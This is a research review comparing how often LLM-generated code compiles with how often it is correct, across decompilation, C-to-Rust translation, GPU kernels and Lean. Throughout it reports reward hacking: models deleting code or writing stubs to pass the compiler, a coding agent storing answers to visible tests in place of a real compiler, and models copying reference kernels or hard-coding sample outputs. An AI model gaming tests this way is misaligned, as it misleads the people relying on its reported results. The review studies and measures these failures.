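
### Decompilers trained partly on the compiler's verdict

Rewarding compilation does not always ruin a model. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two decompilers that made mistakes in `decode6`. Its first model recovers a function's structure, using placeholders such as `var1` for the names, and a second model replaces these with meaningful names. Tan and colleagues trained the first model on examples, then with a reward that was positive only if its output compiled.

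This reward had two other features that made stubs less attractive. The compiler checked the output together with a header from the original program, which contains declarations that the code has to fit. The model also earned more if its placeholders matched those of the original:

```
overlap = placeholders in both versions / placeholders in either version
```

If the original contains ten placeholders and a stub keeps only two, the overlap is 0.2, compared with 1 for a complete function with all the right placeholders. A model that leaves out most of the code therefore loses most of this part of the reward.

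The finished decompiler's output passed the tests for about 70% of functions on HumanEval and about 60% on MBPP. A model that had learned to write stubs could not have passed so many. But these figures measure the whole system, including what it learned from examples, so we can't tell from them how much the compile-based reward contributed.

The overlap also can't detect every mistake. SK2Decompile used the wrong variable in `decode6`, but that variable appears elsewhere in the function, so the mistake neither prevents compilation nor changes the set of names. Code with this mistake can therefore earn the full reward.

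*AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also includes the code's behaviour in the reward. Its model writes a decompiled function, receives any compiler errors or failed tests, and revises the code over several rounds. The reward covers whether the output is valid C, whether it compiles and runs, how it performs on the tests, and how closely it resembles the original. It also penalises a revision that scores worse than the best earlier version, to discourage the model from breaking code that already worked.

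In one of their examples, the original function returns the list 3, 5, 7 for an input of 3. The first decompiled version compiled, so a compile-only reward would have given it the maximum score, but it returned 3, 7, 9 because it calculated the later values incorrectly. The failed test revealed the mistake, and the model corrected the formula in its second attempt.

When given the rough C-like code from a traditional decompiler, AutoDecompiler outperformed the best specialised models of the same size by about 15% on average in tests of behaviour. It can use feedback to revise its answers, whereas most earlier decompilers produce a single version, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

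Jain and colleagues had already added a second signal to the compiler's verdict in 2023, in their method RLCF (reinforcement learning with compiler feedback). They feared that a model trained on the verdict alone would avoid errors by ending the program at once, which is almost exactly what the Rust model did when it learned to write `panic!`.

### What separates collapse from benefit

The best-tested factor is whether the model is rewarded for anything besides compiling. Sun et al., Feng et al. and Anwar et al. each trained the same model with and without a signal about meaning or behaviour, and in all three cases the collapse occurred only without it. The signal does not have to be very accurate. The judge in *CCrepairBench* agreed only moderately with the experts, but that was enough to stop the model from deleting code. A judge can detect an obvious deletion even if it often confuses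 the other categories. Preventing subtler errors probably requires a more accurate signal.

These experiments give much less evidence that rewarding compilation helps once the reward also covers behaviour. The advantage was about five functions out of 145 in Feng and colleagues' experiment and two tasks out of 400 in Li and colleagues', and chance could explain either. In theory, credit for compiling should help most when almost nothing compiles, but neither experiment tested this. Before any of the special training, Feng's model already wrote code that compiled for 47.6% of functions, and Li's already made successful repairs on 38.5% of tasks.

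Whether the model can get code to compile by leaving things out probably matters too. This is an inference, because nobody compared a version of a task that allowed such omissions with one that didn't, but every collapsed model left something out. The C++ model deleted lines, the Rust model wrote functions without the required logic, and Lean accepts statements without the theorem's content. The web-app generator from Yang and colleagues likewise learned to write a skeleton that showed a blank page.

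Omission may also explain why Li's agent only stagnated. In a small, self-contained piece of code, the model can often remove a faulty function without causing new compile errors. In a project with 1,000 files, other files may use that function, and removing it would then cause new errors. Commenting out a single line would still often work, so the agent still had shortcuts, but probably fewer that worked everywhere. The agent was also a much larger model than the others, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

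The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from the original, is another likely factor, but none of these experiments varied it. In theory, the best model under a compile-only reward with this penalty would behave like the original except that it would stop writing code that doesn't compile. That would have made genuine fixes more common in *CCrepairBench*. Sun and colleagues used this penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but the model still collapsed.

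A rough calculation suggests why. If the original model deletes the faulty code in 1% of its repairs and the trained model does so every time, the KL divergence is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.005, while raising the compile rate from 63.9% to 97.0% adds 0.33 to the reward. The coefficient would have to exceed about 0.07 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. Li and colleagues used 0.01, ten times as large but still well below that level. These numbers are only a guide, because implementations differ in how they average the penalty over tokens.

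A low starting compile rate is the weakest of the four explanations. It leaves more room for real improvement, but just as much for tricks. Gemma started with a compile rate of only 22.1% in Lean and still lost more than a third of its faithful statements. How quickly the model can learn to write complete code that compiles seems to matter more. This was difficult for Gemma, whose compile rate reached just 26.9% even when only faithful statements earned the reward. Statements with the wrong meaning were much easier to get past the compiler, and with a compile-only reward they soon dominated its output.

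## Experiments where tests replace the compiler as the target

In the C++, Rust and Lean experiments, rewarding behaviour or meaning as well as compiling prevented the collapse. Tests are a much stronger proxy than the compiler. A Rust function that only stops the program can compile on almost any task, but it fails the first test that expects an answer. Even so, making tests the target may not remove the problem entirely.

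A test suite is finite, though, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. Suppose the tests for the earlier `half` function use only the inputs 5, 8 and −5. A function that stores the correct answers for those three inputs and returns 0 for everything else passes them all.

Developers therefore need a second check that the generator has not optimised for, as they did when the compiler was the target. They can give the generator some tests (the visible tests) and withhold others (the held-out tests). *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes the same arrangement in training, in which a lenient evaluator supplies the reward and a strict one is used only for auditing.

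### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and an average of 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a held-out test might do both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

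The researchers tested three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Software repeatedly prompted each agent to improve its program, using one of three search strategies. AIDE explores several versions and builds on the one that passes the most visible tests. Linear repeatedly revises a single version, and Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version so far.

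In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, whichever strategy it used. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap between the two pass rates with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. The gap also tended to grow with the size of the task. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks whose reference program was under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on some tasks whose reference program was over 25,000 lines.

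Weaker models passed almost as many visible tests as stronger ones but fewer held-out tests. But better models may not always have smaller gaps. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, compared a benchmark's standard set-up with a stricter one and found that scores differed more for newer models, except among GPT models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% in the standard set-up and 82.0% in the strict one. The standard scores partly reflected access to known fixes, which is a different weakness from having too few tests.

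Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, but the gap measures test outcomes, not observed cheating, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) notes. An agent that had never seen the visible tests would probably show a gap too, because combining features is harder than writing them one by one. As with the compile-to-behaviour gap, we need a baseline to tell whether optimisation did harm.

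### Memorised answers and features that fail together

One SpecBench case does have a baseline, an early version of the same program. Codex, working with AIDE, had to write a C compiler. The early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version compiled nothing and instead used a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs, which the agent had obtained from an existing compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Because AIDE selected the version with the higher visible score, it replaced a partly working compiler with the table.

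A database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points, without any deliberate exploit. It handled each feature in a separate piece of code. One held-out query joined a table of employees to a table of departments and grouped the result by a column from the joined tables. The grouping code could not find that column, because the pieces did not share the necessary information. (The benchmark lists only 11 held-out tests for this task, so 35% means about four passes.)

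| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, early version | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| C compiler, stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

Detecting these failures requires different held-out tests. Stored answers fail on almost any new input, so changing a few numbers in the visible tests would expose them. The database would probably pass those altered tests because each feature works on its own. Its fault appears only in tests that combine features. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the agents' programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common.

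Some solutions are partly genuine and partly tailored to the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that noticed which settings the visible tests used and added a special branch for them. The code did real work but might fail under other settings.

Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 in the database task. In the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when the agent could already combine the features but had no reason to try.

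The last compiler in the table shows how a large test suite can omit a whole kind of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision, and it passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench's held-out tests, it handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The standard suite checks only that correct programs produce correct output, so the compiler could pass it without rejecting any invalid programs.

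### GPU code that passed by copying

Held-out inputs don't catch every kind of reward hacking. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model received a working version of each calculation, written with the PyTorch library, and had to replace it with faster code of its own. The reward was:

```
reward = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)   if the kernel is correct
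reward = 0                                      otherwise
```

The training software checked whether each kernel was correct by comparing its output with the reference's on random inputs. The researchers also tried rewarding kernels for compiling or running, but the model then over-optimised for those steps and produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

In early experiments, smaller models often copied the reference into their answer, or wrote code that fell back on it when their own kernel failed. A copy of the reference gives the right output on every input, so differential testing cannot expose it, but it violates the requirement that the model write the kernel itself.

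Baronio and colleagues explain why copying the reference spreads when a task is too hard for the model. In their GRPO training, if one of the 16 answers in a group copies the reference and the other 15 are wrong, the copy receives a reward of 1.3 and an advantage of +3.9, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. If one of those 15 is instead a correct kernel that the model wrote itself, running at half the reference's speed, it receives a reward of 0.8 and an advantage of +1.9, but the copy's advantage is still +3.3. Training would therefore reinforce copying more strongly than a correct first attempt at the task.

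The researchers switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could solve more tasks without shortcuts. On tasks that combined several operations, it still rewrote only the easy ones and left the slow, important one to PyTorch. The researchers then tightened the checks so that an answer earned no reward if it used PyTorch's ready-made operations or certain language constructs that the models had used to fall back on the reference.

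They also fixed a fault in the test software by running the new kernel before the reference. In the original order, the new kernel could receive memory that still held the right answers, so it could pass after calculating only part of the output.

With these changes, training improved correctness on 100 tasks that the model had not trained on. The researchers ran 16 series of up to eight attempts per task. The share of series that produced a correct kernel rose from 11% to 46%, and the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. Baronio and colleagues don't report how often the model cheated before and after the changes, so we can't tell how much the tighter checks contributed.

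Longer optimisation can make such problems worse. In an earlier study included with *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had agents optimise GPU kernels for speed in isolation, then measured whether the kernels also sped up the training of a complete model. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The researchers call every such failure reward hacking, which is too broad, because a kernel can be genuinely faster and still make no difference to a program that spends most of its time on other operations.

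### Hard-coded answers that earned almost nothing

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, looked for cheating in a model's finished output. They trained models to solve programming-contest problems in Python, using tasks, solutions and tests that other language models had written. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended mostly on the tests:

```
reward = −2                              if there is no code or it does not compile
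reward = 5 × tests passed / all tests    otherwise
```

The researchers then inspected 700 programs that a trained model had written for 175 contest problems and found a hacking pattern in 60 (8.6%). Of these, 56 contained stored answers to sample inputs, and the other four returned a constant or similarly trivial guess. All but one of the 60 failed all the hidden tests. The exception passed because it contained a correct general solution alongside the stored answers.

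The cheating therefore barely raised the model's score. Similarly, the stored answers in the C compiler from *SpecBench* failed every held-out test. But the audit checked the code for suspicious patterns, so it would not count a program that lacks these patterns but fails on an unusual combination of inputs.

The audit also doesn't show whether training caused the habit, because Wu and colleagues report no matching inspection of the model before reinforcement learning. They do say that the model began to exploit partial credit in the later stages. The reward makes this plausible. If a problem has 18 tests and a stored answer passes one of them, the program receives 0.28 out of a maximum of 5. But if the other seven answers in its group compile but pass no tests, its advantage is +2.6. Requiring a program to pass every test would remove this incentive, but would leave the model with fewer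 successes to learn from.

This training did more good than harm. On another set of 268 problems, the success rate of the smaller X-Coder model rose from 60.3% to 62.9%. The number of problems without a complete, valid program fell only from about 22 to 20, so most of the improvement came on problems for which the model already wrote valid programs.

Tests can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues had no reference programs for their invented problems, so they ran several models' solutions on each input and took the most common output as the right answer. Human reviewers checked 150 of the tasks and found wrong expected outputs in 12.7%. Most of these errors came from a single fault that the researchers then filtered out, but any remaining errors can penalise a correct program.

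### Choosing among candidates by their behaviour

A similar vote can choose the program itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, use differential testing to pick one of several candidates when no tests or reference program exist. The model first writes 18 candidates for the same task. A fuzzer then runs one of them for a minute to generate test inputs. The software runs every candidate on these inputs and calculates how far apart each pair is:

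```
distance = inputs with different results / inputs compared
```

It then groups the candidates into two clusters by how similarly they behave. It returns the program in the larger cluster whose total distance to the others is smallest. The rationale is that correct programs must all behave alike, whereas wrong ones can go wrong in many ways.

On contest problems, this method raised the success rates of six models by 0.5 to 13.5 points over a single answer. GPT-4o mini gained the most, rising from 40.9% to 54.4%. The smallest gain, GPT-4.1 nano's rise from 44.6% to 45.1%, is probably noise, because two repeat runs of the method scored 44.4% and 44.7%. Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. On an easier set of problems, the same model scored 47.4% with one candidate, 51.9% with four and 54.4% with 18.

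The method compares candidates without further calls to a language model, so it needs less compute than competing methods, but it is not always more accurate. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, it scored 47.9%, compared with 50.8% for choosing the candidate that agreed most often with the others on model-written tests.

Shared errors defeat the method, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model writes 18 Rust translations of `half`, and 12 of them use Rust's `/`, which rounds −2.5 to −2. Those 12 agree on every input. The six correct translations give different results for negative odd numbers, so the software puts them in a smaller cluster and discards them. Better test inputs would separate the two groups more clearly but wouldn't change which is larger.

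Suppose each of 18 candidates has the same probability of being correct, all the wrong ones make the same mistake, and the inputs reveal it. If each candidate is correct 60% of the time, the larger group is correct about 80% of the time, counting half of the ties as correct. If each is correct 40% of the time, the larger group is correct only about 20% of the time, so the user would do better to pick a candidate at random. If the wrong candidates all made different mistakes, the correct ones would usually form the largest group, and the method could work even at 40%.

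Choosing a program by agreement can lower the chance of success on a task because it sometimes discards a correct program, whereas resampling until a draft compiles cannot. The gains that He and colleagues report are only net changes, so the number of semantic regressions they offset is unknown.

Using different models makes shared errors less likely. Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 real contest problems with known answers. A vote among four solutions from one model gave the correct expected output 89.9% of the time. Using two solutions from each of two models raised this to 92.6%, and doubling the number of solutions raised it only to 92.9%. Different models can still make the same mistake because of a shared misconception or an ambiguous description. In a translation task, the developer can compare each candidate with the original program instead of relying on agreement between solutions.

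## Benchmarks that report both compiling and correctness

Several benchmarks from 2026 report both how often generated code compiles and how often it is correct. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that translate C into Rust on 104 programming-contest problems. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) had eight open-weight models translate short programs into C#, Go, Java, Python and Rust. Ludwig and colleagues tested models that convert code written for graphics processors (GPUs) to run on ordinary processors. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied decompilers. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that write mathematical statements in Lean, where faithfulness to the original again takes the place of correctness.

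The table shows a selection of their results, plus one row for DTV, the method that runs the Rust compiler during generation.

| Task | Generator | Compile-pass rate | Functional success rate | Gap (points) | Conditional correctness | Behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to Rust | c2rust (fixed rules) | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.0 | 100% | Fairly strong: 10–200 generated inputs |
| | PtrTrans | 94.2% | 10.6% | 83.7 | 11.2% | Same |
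| | Tymcrat | 81.7% | 21.2% | 60.6 | 25.9% | Same |
| | EvoC2Rust | 25.0% | 1.9% | 23.1 | 7.7% | Same |
| | GPT-4o mini, one draft | 57.0% | 25.2% | 31.8 | 44.2% | Same |
| | GPT-4o mini, repair until it compiles | 96.8% | 46.8% | 50.0 | 48.3% | Same |
| | AdaTrans | 95.5% | 81.1% | 14.4 | 84.9% | Same |
| C to Rust, other programs | Qwen3-4B with DTV | 82.0% | 8.3% | 73.7 | 10.2% | Fairly strong: fuzzed inputs |
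| GPU code, one application (winograd) | Fine-tuned CodeLlama | 93.6% | 0.0% | about 94 | 0% | Fairly strong: fuzzed inputs |
| GPU code, whole programs | Fine-tuned HPC-Coder | 27.7% | 14.9% | 12.8 | 53.8% | Fairly strong: fuzzed inputs |
| Five target languages | Codestral | 86.1% | 56.3% | 29.8 | 65.4% | Moderate: fixed tests, few on some tasks |
| | Dolphin-Phi-2 | 23.7% | 3.8% | 19.9 | 15.9% | Same |
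| Decompilation | IDA, repaired by GLM-4.7 | 69.5% | 2.3% | 67.2 | 3.4% | Few inputs, but all printed output must match |
| Mathematics to Lean | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one draft | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 95.4% | Two language models as judges |
| | GPT-5.2, one draft | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 83.3% | Same |
| | GPT-5.2 with Lean feedback | 89.4% | 55.9% | 33.5 | 62.6% | Same |
| | GPT-5.2 with all tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 66.2% | Same |
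| | Claude Opus 5.5, one draft | 96.0% | 83.3% | 12.8 | 86.7% | One language model as judge |

### Translating C into Rust

A script generated inputs for each contest problem, including boundary values, and a translation had to match the C program's output on every input. This is a demanding check for such short programs, although a later re-test found defects in AdaTrans's output.

PtrTrans had the largest gap of the tools, with 98 translations that compiled and only 11 that were correct. Yuan, Mao and colleagues designed it to translate whole projects (*Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs*, 2026). It analyses how a C project uses each pointer, so that a language model can choose the right kind of Rust reference. It also compiles each translated piece and repairs any errors before moving on to the next. On the smaller of the paper's 16 real projects, its average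 rate of functional equivalence was 29.3% higher than that of an earlier tool that used fuzzing.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues had to repackage each contest program as a one-file project for PtrTrans, and they warn that such changes may have disadvantaged the project-level tools. EvoC2Rust was clearly affected. Its translations often called helper macros that the output didn't define, so only 26 compiled.

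c2rust, which uses no language model, had the gap of zero. It applies a fixed rule to each construct in the C program, and a correct rule preserves the code's behaviour every time. When c2rust can't handle a construct, it leaves out the affected function body. This happened on four problems in this test, three with functions defined inside other functions and one with an unusual kind of array, and none of the four translations compiled. The other 100 compiled and passed every test. Where c2rust leaves code out, a language model can instead write a plausible guess that compiles.

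c2rust preserves behaviour partly by avoiding the hardest part of the task, which is making the code memory-safe. Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't check, such as following a C-style raw pointer. Every file that c2rust produced contained `unsafe` blocks, and they held 97.9% of the lines. If the C program can read memory that it has already freed, the Rust version probably can too, and preventing such errors is usually the reason for moving to Rust.

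AdaTrans used `unsafe` in only 1.2% of its successful translations. This low rate seems to come from the model, since GPT-4o mini used `unsafe` in only 1.1% of files without the repair advice that AdaTrans retrieves for it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, who built AdaTrans, credit that advice instead.

### What compile-only repair added

The same experiment included AdaTrans, which also uses GPT-4o mini. One reduced version ran no tests and only returned compiler errors to the model until the code compiled or 20 rounds had passed, which makes it a useful comparison for judging compiler feedback.

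Compared with a single draft, this raised the compile-pass rate by 39.8 points and functional success by 21.6 points. For every 100 additional programs that compiled, about 54 more were correct. The share of compiling programs that were correct also rose slightly, so repair may have improved the logic too, as *HELIOS* suggested for decompilation.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out that this version did worse than 20 independent drafts, which included at least one correct draft for 61.5% of the problems. But that figure depends on somebody recognising the correct draft, which a user who has only a compiler can't do. On one problem, 42% of 200 drafts compiled and none was correct.

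The complete AdaTrans also runs two or three example tests and reports any failures to the model. It classifies each error, retrieves advice on fixing it, and varies the randomness of the model's output. Functional success rose to 81.1%, but the complete tool had the lowest compile-pass rate of the four versions tested. After a failed test, AdaTrans encourages the model to restructure the program, which sometimes breaks code that compiled. A developer choosing by compile-pass rate would have picked the version without retrieved advice, whose code compiled 98.7% of the time but was correct on only 71.2% of the problems.

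The example tests missed some errors, as small visible test sets usually do. In one run, nine of the 104 translations passed the example tests but failed the larger set.

### GPU code that compiles but is always wrong

Ludwig and colleagues used fine-tuned models to translate parts of 16 applications from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, into OpenMP, which also works on ordinary processors. One application, winograd, performs a calculation common in image recognition. A model based on CodeLlama produced code that compiled for 219 of 234 variants of this program, but all 252 translations tested for behaviour were wrong.

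In the original, each thread computes a row and a column to locate its part of the output. The translation uses the same formula for both, so the threads fill in only the diagonal of the grid. The code still compiles because the row and column are both integers.

Another application, aidw, estimates values on a map from nearby measurements. Two models each produced code that compiled on 102 of 103 variants, but one model's code was correct on 43 of 92 and the other's on all 92.

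The gaps between the compile-pass and correctness rates in this benchmark are approximate, because the compile-pass rates average five sets of program variants and the correctness rates use one. For an application called attention, the published figures are 12% compiling and 48% correct, which would be impossible on the same set. The 252 winograd failures are also not independent, because all the variants come from one program and may repeat the same mistake.

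Some other zero scores for correctness are less reliable. With one model, the neuron simulation compiled on every variant but was never correct. However, the original CUDA program also failed on some of the generated inputs. Ludwig and colleagues did not report this problem for winograd.

Their whole-program results count compilation and correctness out of the same 47 applications. The best fine-tuned model translated 13 of them into code that compiled, and seven of those translations were correct. Before fine-tuning, 11 of the same model's translations compiled and three were correct. Fine-tuning on short pieces of code thus seems to have helped this model with whole programs, but it made the other two models worse.

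### How the target language changes the gap

The "compile" column in *CodeTransBenchmark* gives the percentage of translations that failed to compile, so Codestral's 13.89% means that 86.11% of its translations compiled.

Codestral was the best of the eight models and Dolphin-Phi-2 the worst, yet Codestral's gap was ten points larger. The gap can't exceed the compile-pass rate, so a generator whose code rarely compiles can't have a large one. Across the eight models, the gap varied only from 19.9 to 33.7 points, while conditional correctness varied from 15.9% to 65.4%.

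The target language also affects when errors appear. When Codestral translated into Python, fewer than 0.2% of its programs failed to compile, but 31.6% failed while running. In Go, 34.2% failed to compile, often because of unused imports or variables. A mistake that stops compilation in one language may appear only at run time in another, so a stricter compiler can narrow the gap between the share of programs that compile and the share that are correct, without making more programs correct.

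A model's score also depends on how the benchmark extracts code from the model's replies. Codestral often added explanations, which break a program if they end up in the source file. Its functional success rate was 23.7% when Kowalczuk and colleagues removed only the formatting marks around the code, and 56.3% when they used a more flexible method to separate code from text in the same replies.

The models then had one chance to repair their failed translations, using compiler errors, crash messages or failed tests. Codestral's functional success rose by 14 points to 70.3%, while its compile-pass rate rose by only 5.2 points, so the gap between them narrowed from 29.8 to 20.9 points. The gap could narrow because the feedback covered behaviour as well as compilation. However, the feedback came from the same tests that determined the final score, not from held-out inputs.

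### Decompiled programs that link but rarely match

*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* contains 240 small functions, grouped into eight source files. Liu, Huang and colleagues compiled these with different settings to produce 640 programs, then ran five traditional decompilers on them. The output rarely compiles, so a language model had up to 50 rounds to repair it. A repair counted as successful if the code compiled and its parts could be linked into a runnable program. The repair system could add minimal stand-ins for missing functions and did not check behaviour.

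The paper's main result for IDA, the best decompiler, is that 65–74% of its outputs link, but only 20.6–22.3% show any matching behaviour and 1.2% match the original's printed output exactly. These percentages do not share a denominator, and the 65–74% range excludes the weakest repair model, with which only 51% of IDA's outputs linked.

The counts for IDA with GLM-4.7 as the repair model are clearer:

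| Result | Programs | Share of all 640 | Share of the 445 that linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked after repair | 445 | 69.5% | 100% |
| At least some output matched | 132 | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| All output matched | 15 | 2.3% | 3.4% |

Across all five decompilers, 24 of 1,945 linked programs (1.2%) matched exactly. IDA's rate is two or three times as high, depending on the denominator, but still very low.

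An exact match is also a strict test, because each program contains 30 functions on average. If every function independently had a 90% chance of being right, only about 4% of 30-function programs would match completely. A crash in an early function can also prevent later ones from running. Still, about 70% of IDA's linked programs failed the looser test of partial agreement, so strict scoring explains only part of the drop.

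In one example, a function checks five numbers in turn and returns the position of the first that is zero or negative. The decompiler Angr recovered the function's structure but declared the numbers as unsigned, a type that can't hold negative values. In that type, −1 becomes a very large positive number, so the recovered function skips it. The code still compiles, and it gives the right answer as long as no input is negative.

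Better repair brought some real benefit. The strongest repair model got 141 more of IDA's programs to link than the weakest. If the percentages for the other two repair models are also shares of all 640 programs, 27% to 30% of the linked programs showed some matching behaviour whichever model repaired them, and the share was no lower for the strongest model than for the weakest. By this loose measure, the additional programs were therefore no less likely than the rest to show matching behaviour.

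### Lean statements with the wrong meaning

Zhang and colleagues collected 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They counted a Lean version as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at least nine out of ten for matching the original. Across eight systems, the share of versions that compiled was 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points higher than the share counted as faithful.

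The gap was largest for an agent that used GPT-5.2 with several tools. It produced 198 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 131 of them. One rejected statement was about a set of matrices that contains all products and inverses of its members, and so must contain the identity matrix. The agent had left out the condition that every matrix in the set must be invertible. Lean's library assigns an inverse of zero to matrices that have none, so the Lean version allowed a set containing only the zero matrix, which makes the claim false.

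Human reviewers examined all 67 rejections and judged 54 to be real errors (23.8 of the 29.5 points) and the other 13 statements to be faithful. An expert also checked 70 statements that both judges had accepted, and rejected three of them. Correcting for both kinds of mistake would put the agent's true success rate at about 61%, above the measured 57.7%.

To see where the gap came from, the researchers ran the agent with every combination of three tools: feedback from Lean, search, and first drafts from a specialised model. On average, Lean feedback raised the compile-pass rate by 49.3 percentage points and the rate of faithful statements by 27.2. The other 22.1 points, 45% of the compile-pass gain, were statements that compiled but failed the check of meaning. Some of these were probably faithful, since the judges were wrong about a fifth of the statements they rejected from the complete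 agent.

Adding feedback to an agent with no tools made 90 more statements faithful and caused eight semantic regressions, which may be due to chance. Adding search to the agent with feedback produced 30 new successes and 25 losses, so it had little overall effect.

With feedback available, 82.9% of runs that took one or two steps ended in a faithful statement, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, so this doesn't show that the extra attempts did harm. Still, a statement that compiles only after many steps is worth checking more carefully.

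### Newer models and the limits of the judge

Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models without tools. GPT-6 Astra wrote statements that compiled 94.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote statements that compiled 96.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's statements. It had accepted only 20.7% of the statements it wrote itself in one draft.

The measured gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points greatly overstate the errors found. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections, with access to Lean, and classified only four as translation errors, which would reduce the gaps to 0.4 and 1.3 points. This review method missed about one error in six in earlier tests against human labels, and Claude was partly reviewing its own work here. In nine cases where GPT-5.2 gave two statements different grades, Lean proved that they were equivalent, a result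 that doesn't depend on any reviewer.

The judge's mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a model's compiling statements are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are unfaithful, the share falls to 8%. Even a perfect model would have a measured gap of about ten points between compiling and correctness.

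The newer models therefore seem to make far fewer errors, but their exact error rates are unknown because nobody reviewed the statements the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

### Why the gaps cannot be averaged

An average of the gaps in the first table would have no clear meaning, because the benchmarks differ in what counts as compiling. A Python program "compiles" with almost no type checking, while a decompiled program in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* has to link after up to 50 rounds of repair. The behavioural checks differ just as much, and a weak check makes the gap look smaller because it misses errors. Even on the same 104 C programs, the gap is zero for c2rust and 83.7 points for PtrTrans, so an average would describe neither tool.

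A gap between compiling and correctness in a single generator also doesn't show that optimising for compilation caused it. GPT-4o mini, with a single draft, was correct more than twice as often as PtrTrans. This may not be due to PtrTrans's compiler checks, because it also divides up the program, adds information about pointers and follows a process designed for larger projects. To isolate the effect of the checks, somebody would have to run PtrTrans on the same problems with them switched off.

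The experiments with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 compared versions with and without compiler feedback. In both, feedback widened the gap between compiling and correctness but also produced many more correct results, as it did when Claude Opus 4.8 translated C into Rust.

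## Re-tests of published translators and decompilers

Many of the figures so far come from people testing systems they built. In autumn 2026, two studies re-tested systems other researchers had published. Liu and colleagues, whose fuzzing exposed the errors in `decode6`, tested decompilers, and Hassnain tested C-to-Rust translators.

### Rewriting Ghidra's output

When a conventional decompiler such as Ghidra can't work out a type from machine code, it writes a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which means four bytes of unknown type. As a result, its output often doesn't compile. Some LLM-based decompilers rewrite this output as cleaner C. Others generate C directly from assembly, the readable form of machine code.

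Liu and colleagues tested eight LLM-based systems in nine configurations, because they used one general-purpose model, GLM-5.2, in both roles. They kept the developers' published settings, except that they replaced GPT-3.5 with a newer language model in DeGPT. They also tested Ghidra and Hex-Rays, the conventional decompilers whose output the rewriting systems start from.

The main test set consisted of 300 C functions from 106 GitHub repositories, chosen without looking at any model's output. Nine did not build in the test software, which left 291. A fuzzer spent up to ten minutes generating inputs for each original function, and these inputs ran 90% of its lines on average. A decompiled function counted as a match if it behaved like the original on all of these inputs.

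| System | Starts from | Compiles | Matches | Compiles but differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Machine code | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| DeGPT with Qwen | Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% | 5% |
| Hex-Rays | Machine code | 81% | 78% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting | Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays' output | 41% | 32% | 9% |
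| Idioms | Hex-Rays' output | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2, direct | Assembly | 41% | 28% | 13% |
| Nova | Assembly | 11% | 3% | 8% |
| AutoDecompiler | Assembly | 7% | 2% | 5% |
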